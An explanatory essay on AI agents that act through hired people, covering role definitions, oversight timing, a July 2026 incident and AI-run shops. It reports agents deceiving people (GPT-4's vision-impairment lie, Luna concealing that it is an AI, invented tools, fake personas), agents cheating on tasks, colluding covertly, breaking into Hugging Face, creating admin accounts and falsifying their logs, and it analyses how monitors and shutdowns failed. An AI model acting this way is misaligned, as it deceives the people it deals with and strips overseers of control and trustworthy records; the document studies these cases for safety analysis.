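# AI agents that act through people: how they differ from autonomous AI, and who is responsible for harm

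## What it means for people to carry out an AI system's instructions

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, with a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) choosing each step. Most agents act through other software to search the web, edit files, send email and place orders. They cannot do many useful physical tasks themselves, such as opening a door, changing a dressing or handing over a parcel. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of agents that have bodies, similarly describes a digital agent's immediate actions as digital, with physical consequences only when an outside system produces them.

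That outside system can be a robot, but people are easier to find. An agent can message someone, ask them to do a task, read the reply and then send the next task. The person needs no special equipment, but the agent needs a way to send messages and, if the person is a stranger, a way to pay them.

When people carry out an AI system's instructions, a person performs every physical action. This makes the arrangement safer than a machine acting alone only if that person understands what they are doing and is free to refuse. It also makes it less clear who is to blame for harm, because software chooses the action and a person performs it.

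### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company that grows tomatoes gives an agent the goal of keeping a greenhouse below 30 degrees. The thermometer reads 33, so the model chooses to open the roof vents halfway. Software sends the command to the vent motors, waits ten minutes and adds a new reading of 29 to the text the model works from. The model then chooses its next step, perhaps to leave the vents alone and check again in an hour. This cycle of choosing a step, acting, observing the result and choosing again is the agent loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the field, traces the loop to early research systems such as ReAct, which alternated a model's reasoning with actions and their results.

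OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document from 2023, includes a real example of a model using tools. A tester asked the model to find and buy a chemical similar to a leukaemia drug. The prompt required the model to write a thought, an action and the input for that action, after which the surrounding program filled in an observation. When the model gave a compound's name to a tool that accepted only a structural code, the observation was an error message, and the model then looked up the code. A language model by itself only produces text, so the surrounding program has to carry out the actions and return the results. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, calls that program "scaffolding" and uses the word "agent" only for the model and the scaffolding together.

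Suppose the company replaces the vent motors with a caretaker who has a phone. The model chooses the same step, and the software sends a text message: open the roof vents halfway, wait ten minutes, send a photo of the thermometer. The caretaker climbs a ladder, turns a crank and sends back a photo showing 29. The model's inputs and outputs are almost the same as before, but the instruction now takes effect only if the caretaker goes along with it, and the result reaches the model only as the caretaker reports it. The caretaker may misread the message, decide that halfway is too much with a storm coming, or stay in the shed and send yesterday's photo.

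The caretaker is an executor, a person who carries out a step the model has chosen. In a human-executed loop, executors carry out some or all of the steps. An autonomous agent, like the one with the motors, chooses its steps and carries them out through software or machines, without a person acting at each one.

### The other parties

Several other people and organisations are involved in the greenhouse example. The developer is the organisation that built the model. The deployer, here the tomato company, gives the agent its goal, money, accounts and permissions. Many writers call the deployer the "user" or "principal" instead. If the company had no caretaker, it could let the agent find one through a labour marketplace, a platform where customers post tasks and strangers do them for pay. An approver, such as a manager who has to confirm every purchase above a certain sum, may allow or block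 a step but does not carry it out. The victim is whoever a step harms, which could easily be the caretaker on the ladder.

One person can hold several of these roles, but assuming that this is always the case causes much confusion. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the party that delegates a goal, the person who operates the system for that party, and the people whom the system's actions affect. Those affected may never have delegated anything or used the system, so they need their own ways to be notified, complain and get a remedy.

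The developer is the party an executor is least likely to think about. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of agents that hire people, describes a chain from user to agent to "tasker" (Krook's word for the executor). The developer also influences this chain, because the agent follows the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's request. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls relationships between people and AI "layered", because a provider shapes an exchange that seems to have only two parties. A hired executor's instructions reflect both the developer, who shaped the model, and the deployer, who set its goal, but the message they receive need not mention either.

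### What "human in the loop" runs together

Policy writers commonly call a person placed in an automated process a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as lawmakers tend to use it, to mean anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, whether to change, approve or immediately implement it. The definition does not require the person to be effective, because the laws the paper surveys regularly put people into automated processes without ensuring they can do what the law expects of them.

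People have very different amounts of control depending on whether they change, approve or implement an AI system's instructions. Someone who takes advice still makes the choice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that carries out transactions worth millions. An investor who considers a recommendation and then buys something else has used the software's input but made the decision themselves.

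An approver is asked to accept a step that the system has already chosen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that writes a research report. If the user is a consultant, the agent asks what they want from the report, whereas if the user is an approver, it picks a format and asks them to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever comes up. A misaligned agent (one whose objective runs against its user's) could exploit this to gradually win consent for riskier actions.

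An executor performs the action. One way to tell an executor from an approver is to ask what would happen if the person went home for the day. Without an approver, the system would still be able to act, with only a rule against it, whereas without an executor it would have no means to act. Executors therefore have real power, at least in principle, because they can withhold their labour, but this doesn't give them a right to see the plan.

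Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user of an agent (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), but not executor. A collaborator does carry out tasks, but from a plan they can read and edit. All five roles belong to the person who made the original request, which excludes a stranger who takes a job from an agent. The omission is reasonable in a framework about users, but it means the framework does not cover the caretaker.

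### Three questions for sorting cases

Job titles are a poor guide to any of this, and so is the mere presence of a person. Three questions do better:

1. Who chose the step?
2. Who performs it?
3. Who can stop it, and knows enough to do so?

The last question combines power and knowledge because, to be much of a check, a person must both understand what is happening and be able to stop it.

When a driver follows satellite navigation, the software chooses each turn and the driver performs it, so the driver is an executor. But the driver also picked the destination, can see the road, and can ignore a dangerous instruction, and so has both knowledge and power. Who makes the choice depends partly on the size of the step. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a route planner. The first offers a single route to accept or reject, the second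 offers several with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the third asks about the purpose of the trip and may suggest the train instead. A driver who picks from the labelled list has chosen the route, though the software still chooses the turns.

A nurse giving treatment from an AI-generated plan is harder to classify. If a doctor reads the plan, questions it and changes a dose, the doctor has chosen the treatment using the software's advice. If the doctor signs forty plans in an hour, the software's plan determines the treatment, the doctor approves it and the nurse carries it out. The nurse's training and ability to see the patient are often enough to catch a plainly wrong dose, but may not be enough to catch a plausible dose based on a misread scan. The answer to the third question therefore depends on the particular error, and a description of the workflow can't settle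 it in advance.

A programmer who clicks "accept" on a proposed change is an approver, because the software both wrote the change and will apply it. This is one of the better settings for approval because, as Zhu and Cai point out, version control shows exactly what has changed, tests can catch some mistakes, and a failed change is often easy to reverse. If the programmer instead copies a command from a chat window and runs it by hand, the programmer is an executor. The keystrokes hardly differ and the programmer knows just as much in both cases, but only in the first did the software have the access to carry out the action itself.

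An agent may also find and pay a courier. Krook reproduces a February 2026 posting in which an agent sought someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. A courier who took that job would know what they were carrying and who wanted it, and the delivery would be unlikely to harm anyone. If the job were instead to take a sealed bag to an address, the courier could still refuse but would have little to base a refusal on. The deployer may know the goal without watching the individual steps, and the marketplace's operator may see only the posting. Quite possibly, nobody would have both the power to stop the delivery and the knowledge to see why they should.

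How often a person takes part does not show how much control they have over the job. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the set-ups with the most human input have the greatest potential for safety, but they also stipulate that the human in their model is not the AI's "subordinate labourer". That stipulation is important because a courier who trades twenty messages with an agent gives it plenty of input, and each reply may alter what the agent does next, but the courier has no say in the job's overall direction.

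### Deciding and acting are separate scales

The courier's agent makes every decision, but the courier does all the physical work. The agent therefore has no obvious place on the single scale people often use to rank automated systems, which runs from full human control to full autonomy.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In an elevator, acting is highly automated but deciding is hardly automated at all, since the passenger picks the floor. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator to show that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. Nobody operates the cabin any more, but if the loop includes the choice of floor, a human does most of the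 deciding and the machine only carries it out. An executor in a human-executed loop has the elevator's role, carrying out what the AI system decides. The person who sat opposite Lee Sedol in 2016 had the same role, placing stones on the Go board for DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

Recent work on agents makes the same distinction in other terms. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent runs without its user's involvement, from agency, its capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and "efficacy", meaning causal impact on the environment, on separate scales. They also describe "mediated" environments, in which an agent can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries. This is close to a separate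 category for human-executed loops.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy from 0 to 5. An agent with comprehensive impact rates 5 in a physical environment, where it acts through its own mechanisms, and 4 in a mediated one, where it acts through an intermediary. Mediation also lowers the rating by one point at every lower level of impact above mere observation. They offer the numbers as a heuristic and say that the weights may need adjusting. That seems right, because subtracting a point assumes that the intermediary adds some safety. Their definition of mediation covers intermediaries who interpret, decide or act, so an agent gets the same reduction whether it acts through a doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis or a courier carrying a sealed bag, though the case for the reduction is much stronger with the doctor.

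### Asking for help and handing over work

A person who helps an agent is not always working for it. Agents often stop to ask for a missing password, a ruling on two conflicting policies, or permission to do something irreversible. Zhu and Cai call this escalation and distinguish it from delegating a whole job to a human. Their list of escalations includes physical manipulation, so physical tasks can count as escalation too. The more useful distinction is probably whether the person knows and controls the goal. If an agent asks its own deployer to plug in a cable, the deployer knows what the project is for and can call it off, whereas a stranger paid by the agent to plug it in knows only the task.

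Zhu and Cai describe technical standards for escalation that let an agent pause during a task, ask its user a structured question and continue from the answer. They found much less support for delegation to people. As of August 2026, none of the systems and specifications they examined set out a general way to recruit, pay, prioritise and check arbitrary human work across institutions, though marketplaces had begun to supply parts of one. They worry that an agent with a budget can pay someone to be physically present, or to use access that depends on their identity, and so get around the technical limits its deployer placed on it.

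### The TaskRabbit episode

The best-known early case of an AI system using a hired person comes from the testing of GPT-4, and people tend to remember it as more autonomous than it was. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources unaided. One test used TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. In OpenAI's five-bullet account, the model messages a worker to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. The model, prompted to reason out loud, writes that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and the worker then provides the results. Joseph Cox described the same sequence in Vice and presented that last step as the outcome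 of the experiment.

The evaluators later published a fuller record, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows that the idea of hiring someone came from them, not the model. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They had not yet built a tool for browsing the web, so a researcher stood in for one. The model wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and the researcher carried them out and described the resulting page in text. By the definition above, the researcher was an executor too.

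The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it hit another CAPTCHA and reasoned that it could pass the puzzle to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced this reasoning with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but a second puzzle appeared, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse, and it invented the vision impairment without a script. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but by the time the model had left five stars and a 10 per cent tip and gone back to submit the solution, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the run there to avoid bothering the worker again.

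The researchers chose to hire a person and later to go back to that person, and they carried out every click. The model chose the wording, the worker and the lie. The researchers could have stopped the run at any moment and knew everything about it. The worker could have stopped too, but asked for the fact that mattered most to that decision and got a false answer. The episode is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone, and OpenAI reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. It also provides evidence, though from a single case, that a model would deceive an executor who might refuse to help if told the truth, because the model came up with the lie itself.

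Agents no longer need a person to do much of what the researcher did. They now operate browsers themselves, and on RentAHuman, the marketplace that *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines, they can hire and pay people through a programming interface without opening a web page.

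## How human execution changes speed, scale, reach and skill

An agent that can both run software and hire people can often complete a step either way. For example, it can order a part from a supplier's website or pay someone to buy it at a shop. The choice affects how fast a plan moves, where it can be carried out, and how much chance an overseer (anyone who watches the agent and can stop it) has to catch a harmful plan. Neither using software nor hiring people is more dangerous in every respect.

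| | Usually more dangerous | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Autonomous agent | It can finish before anyone looks |
| Simultaneous actions | Autonomous agent | Copies of a program start at once, while people take time to find and brief |
| Cost per action | Autonomous agent for digital steps, human-executed loop for physical ones | Cheap steps allow many attempts, and hiring a person usually costs less than building a robot |
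| Physical reach | Human-executed loop | People can work almost anywhere, with ordinary tools |
| Legal identity | Human-executed loop | People can sign, enter and pass identity checks |
| Practical skill | Human-executed loop, if the executors are skilled | The agent gains abilities that software and robots lack |
| Traces left | Depends on who controls the logs | Software records more, but an agent may be able to alter the record |
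| Ease of stopping | Autonomous agent | It can keep working on computers its overseers have not checked |

These are typical cases, and a slow program or a very well-organised crew could reverse some of them.

### What a slow plan gives an overseer

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps. An autonomous agent that does them in order, at 10 seconds each, finishes in about 2 hours 47 minutes. If people carry out the plan instead and each step takes half an hour, the work adds up to 500 hours. Twenty people sharing the work could finish in 25 hours, provided they never rest or wait for one another.

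Usually they will have to wait, since nobody can deliver a parcel that someone else has yet to collect. If 100 of the steps must follow one another, those alone take 50 hours, and no amount of hiring shortens them. In general, with N steps of length t, p executors and a longest chain of L dependent steps, the total time T satisfies

T ≥ max(N × t ÷ p, L × t).

Dividing the work among the executors gives a minimum of 25 hours, but the chain of dependent steps takes 50, so the plan needs at least 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour working days. Adding people beyond ten executors doesn't lower this minimum. Software must also complete dependent steps in order, but an agent that can run enough copies of itself finishes 100 of them in 17 minutes.

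How much the delay helps depends on how fast the overseer reacts. CyberScoop, a news site about computer security, reports that OpenAI will now alert its staff within 30 minutes when it detects a problem in its testing. In 30 minutes, the software agent working in order takes 180 steps, or 18 per cent of the plan. Twenty human executors complete at most 20 steps, or 2 per cent, and a chain of dependent steps advances by only one. The overseer of the human-executed loop therefore has time to read the results so far, ask what the next step is for and cancel the rest. The delay helps less if the harm comes early. If the third step is the dangerous one, the overseer has only an hour before it starts.

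### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI adopted the 30-minute rule after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were running with reduced safeguards for a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the dangerous actions.

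OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

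Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scoring system would also check how they got those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

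OpenAI reports that the agents in the attack went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of computers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

OpenAI's staff had a warning before any of this, when a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on 27 June in an earlier run of the same test. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server. It repaired the server and restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

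Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert, this time about activity inside OpenAI's network, led OpenAI to stop the test. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

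These dates show the limits of the timing argument, because a 50-hour plan carried out by people, starting on 9 July, would also have finished long before OpenAI understood what was happening. A plan's slowness helps prevent harm only if someone who can stop it notices a warning and interprets it correctly, and in June the people who saw the warning misjudged it. Scale probably matters more here than speed. An agent that needed 700 people would have had to recruit and brief each of them, and any of them might have refused or told someone. The 700 software agents needed only to find the message board, although some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

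The incident is a poor guide to how often deployed agents do such things, because OpenAI had switched off protections that its products use. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour.

### Records and off switches

Autonomous agents can leave detailed records. METR had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions, reasoning and messages to one another. Its investigators could not read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of credits for running models. The agents under investigation had also tried to falsify their own records, and had succeeded in places, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

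An agent cannot edit a person's memory or the copy of an instruction on that person's phone, and payments leave records with a bank or marketplace. But nothing automatically logs what someone does by hand. If the greenhouse caretaker opens the vents a quarter of the way but reports opening them halfway, the agent's log will show them half open. Human execution is therefore harder to reconstruct than software execution when the software logs are complete and the agent cannot alter them. If the agent can tamper with its logs, witnesses become more valuable, although each may have seen only part of the plan.

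In principle, software is easier to stop than people because someone can switch it off. But Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective, and the July incident supports them. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after the alert on 19 July, but its responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. The attack on Hugging Face had faded earlier, without any action by OpenAI. Many agents' runs ended at the same time on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, suggests that these agents may have used up their computing allowance, and says that Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

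Switching off an agent that acts through people stops new instructions, so most of the people carrying out its instructions will finish their current step and then wait for the next one. That makes the operation easier to stop than a program that has spread to other machines. But switching off the agent doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent. If it has told 20 people to do something at noon on Friday, shutting it down on Thursday won't stop them unless somebody contacts all 20.

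### Cost, reach and identity

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis of how AI could transform physical production, uses a wage range of $13 to $26 an hour for labourers in the United States. At those rates, the 500 hours of work in the timing example would cost $6,500 to $13,000 before any marketplace fees. A software step costs only the computing it uses, typically a small fraction of that. This low cost makes an autonomous agent more dangerous when repeated attempts make success more likely, because it can fail thousands of times and try again, whereas people expect payment for failed attempts too. A spending limit also restricts an agent much more if it has to hire people, because $100 buys only about four to eight hours of labour.

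Physical steps, by contrast, are often easier to carry out through a person than through a robot. A robot has to exist, be in the right place and suit the job, while a person can often walk there. Zhu and Cai conclude that robots and automated laboratories are feasible within limits, but have not yet been shown to work reliably unattended in open settings. Software can control a growing range of equipment with digital interfaces. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, previewed a standard that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. But software can't act directly on most doors, ladders or hospital patients, so human execution remains the more dangerous route to physical harm.

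Online, an agent can sometimes invent a person or use a real person's identity. Mollick describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used real users' login details. Neither method works when a receptionist asks to see a passport. For that, an agent needs an executor, who can also sign a lease or open a bank account.

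Such checks confirm who is at the desk, but not who chose the action. A hired person with a clean record can therefore make an agent's plan look more trustworthy than it is. This makes human execution more dangerous wherever an identity check is the main safeguard, though it also gives investigators a named person to question.

### Practical skill in the laboratory

Laboratory work is a useful test of whether an agent can gain skill through other people, because written instructions leave out much of what experienced lab workers know.

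In late 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, ran an almost purely human-executed loop. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how its GPT-5 model tried to improve a routine procedure for assembling and copying DNA. In each round the model proposed eight to ten variants, scientists tested them and uploaded the results, and the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists gave the model no guidance beyond clarifying questions. After five rounds on one half of the procedure and one on the other, the combined changes yielded 79 times as many verified copies from the same amount of DNA. Each round took a day or two, so the five rounds needed at least five days however many scientists took part.

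This is good evidence that a model can direct skilled people through a series of experiments and get a useful result. It doesn't show that the model directs them better than they would direct themselves, because there was no comparison group of scientists who chose their own changes. OpenAI was also testing its own model. Many of the promising variants did less well when the scientists repeated the experiments, although the 79-fold figure comes from repeated experiments.

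Novices did much worse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants worked independently for eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

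The models may still have helped a little. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages, and a pooled analysis estimated that their success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have moderately lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

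Models help novices more with computer-based work than with physical laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The natural explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people.

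Bad advice also explains part of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial for a task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the language-model group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them had then succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could work, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29). The higher figure probably overstates hands-on skill, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

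Other evidence points to a larger benefit for novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It also reports that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts when experiments went wrong.

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial chose what to ask, so they were not really executors either, and 40 per cent of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial did not test an agent that chose each step and required a photograph after it. Such an agent would catch some errors that these participants never mentioned.

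Skilled execution doesn't fix a bad plan. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The two best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' own decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it.

On present evidence, an AI agent that acts through people is most capable, and so potentially most dangerous, when those people are already skilled. But skilled people are also the most likely to recognise what they are making. A trained biologist hired by an agent can do the lab work well, but can also give others an informed account of it. Novices may be unable to do either.

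### Human labour as a stage before robots

All of these comparisons could change if robots take over the physical steps. Davidson and Hadshar expect that to happen, and describe AI-directed human labour as an early stage in a longer transformation. They argue that AI will automate thinking before physical work, because cognitive tasks have more recorded data and fewer real-world complications. Human physical labour will still be useful at that point. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so an AI system could watch them work and advise them in real time. It could also redesign whole factories and coordinate large numbers of people on one project.

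Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs, then round down from twelve. After that, human limits would hold production back, and demand for more physical labour would drive the development of robots. Robots can help build more robots, so their numbers could keep multiplying, unlike a human workforce. A last stage would use machines too small to see. In a newer case for the robot stage, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

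The tenfold figure is uncertain. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the same advantage twice. The best manual workers may also owe their speed to practice and dexterity, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. The modest results in Hong and colleagues' trial are consistent with that concern, although the models have since improved. Davidson and Hadshar present their work as a rough research note, say that none of the stages is inevitable, and acknowledge that directing workers so closely could reduce the workers' freedom.

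A "temporary" stage could also last a long time. Davidson and Hadshar themselves say that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. They tentatively estimate that abundant AI labour could cut the doubling time to around a year.

Two tests suggest that robots cannot yet fully replace people in laboratories. When OpenAI and Red Queen Bio had a robot repeat part of their experiment, the results showed a similar relative improvement, but the colony counts (a measure of successful copies) were about a tenth of those human scientists obtained. *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on laboratory robotics, cites a test in which experts judged that only 24.9 per cent of 607 protocols sent to an automated laboratory could be executed.

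The robot in *BioAgent* (2026) did better, completing a 20-step task in 66 per cent of runs and a 31-step task in 58 per cent. If each step was equally likely to fail, about 98 per cent of steps succeeded. At that rate, the robot would complete the 100-step chain from the timing example only about once in six to eight attempts.

Some physical work already doesn't need a person. Agents run some chemistry equipment directly, and a greenhouse with motorised vents doesn't need a caretaker to turn the crank. Machines are therefore likely to take over tasks gradually within each workplace, as Davidson and Hadshar also expect, and a single plan may use software, robots and people together. Each task that passes from a person to a machine removes some of the delay that an overseer could have used to intervene.

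Robots also replace only some of what executors provide. A robot can lift a crate, but even a better robot can't meet a legal requirement for a person's signature or a face that matches a passport. A firm with a fully automated warehouse may still need someone to sign the customs declaration. If an agent has filled in the form, the person who signs and submits it is the agent's executor.

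## Whether workers catch an AI manager's mistakes

People who carry out an agent's instructions may notice mistakes the agent missed, which is a common reason to expect human execution to be safer. Two small businesses that opened in April 2026 give some idea of how well this works. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, put an agent named Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco and one named Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The staff caught some mistakes, mostly in steps the agents could not carry out without them. They learned of other mistakes too late to stop them, and some mistakes were not in any instruction.

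### The shop in San Francisco

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop, Andon Market, and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Luna wrote Andon Labs' post *On Running a Real Business* 13 days after the shop opened, and listed consignment deals, relationships with local artists and a new book club among its results so far.

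The model behind Luna has changed. In April, SFist (2026), a local news site, identified it as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For August, Stan still names Sonnet 4.6, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the newer Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from 2 December, shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the tablet at the counter. Luna's record therefore covers more than one model, and the latest may make fewer of the mistakes described here.

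Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026). It turned down computer science students who were curious about the experiment, because they had no retail experience. It chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, quotes Luna's reasoning that this "would confuse candidates and probably scare off good professionals". According to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, Luna admitted it was an AI only under pressure, for instance when candidates asked it to turn on its camera. It treated suppliers the same way.

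This secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch, whether or not the law requires disclosure. An employee who believes the manager is human may assume that a strange order makes sense, while one who knows it is a language model has reason to ask whether the order overlooks a basic fact, such as the café having no stove.

Luna has also made false claims about itself. It told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market", although Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines that agents ran in company offices, includes a conversation in which an earlier agent claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When an Andon Labs employee doubted this, the agent invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool. The employee was in a good position to doubt the claim because Andon Labs had built the system and knew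 what tools it contained, whereas a new shop assistant would have had little basis for doubting it.

### Eggs, tomatoes and the steps that need a barista

Mona, the café's agent, runs on Google's Gemini. It started with more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*, and much of that went on setup. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May, about three weeks after opening, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left.

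*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's purchases. In the first week of stocking the café, which had no stove, Mona ordered 120 eggs. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

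Ordering the eggs and heating them in the oven were both bad ideas, but the staff stopped only the heating, because Mona needed a barista for that and could order eggs by itself. The café is a human-executed loop in which some steps, including most of the purchasing, run through software. The staff had no say in the egg order until Mona had placed it, so they could only find a use for the eggs or shelve them. Executors check the steps they carry out, and an agent with better software tools needs them for fewer steps.

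The staff could see some problems but not fix them. Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini* reports that Mona sent its workers messages at all hours. A barista can ignore a message sent at midnight, but that doesn't stop Mona from sending more.

A person on site can also make up for what an agent misses. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) tried to buy a candle from Andon Market in April, Luna asked over the phone which candle it was, but the candle had no label. An Andon Labs employee was there that day helping customers check out. Such help keeps a shop running but makes the agent look more capable than it is.

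None of this shows how often staff catch mistakes. Andon Labs chose which stories to publish, and it couldn't report mistakes that nobody noticed. The baristas may have caught nearly every bad instruction, or only those that were comically wrong.

### Mistakes that no single step reveals

Workers can spot some mistakes from a single instruction, as when a barista sees that an egg shouldn't go in a high-speed oven. But many management mistakes show only when someone compares several decisions that each look reasonable. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to an earlier story on the same site headlined "AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles". A woman who accepts a job offer from Luna sees one salary, which may be fair by local standards, and she can't tell that it is lower than a man's until she learns what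 he earns. Similarly, one box of candles is sensible stock for a gift shop, and whoever unpacks it would need to know about the other orders to see a problem.

Omissions are even harder to catch. SFist reports that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. A worker can question an instruction, but here there was none. An employee could have asked why no schedule had arrived, but that means working out what the manager should have done, which is closer to supervising Luna than to working for it.

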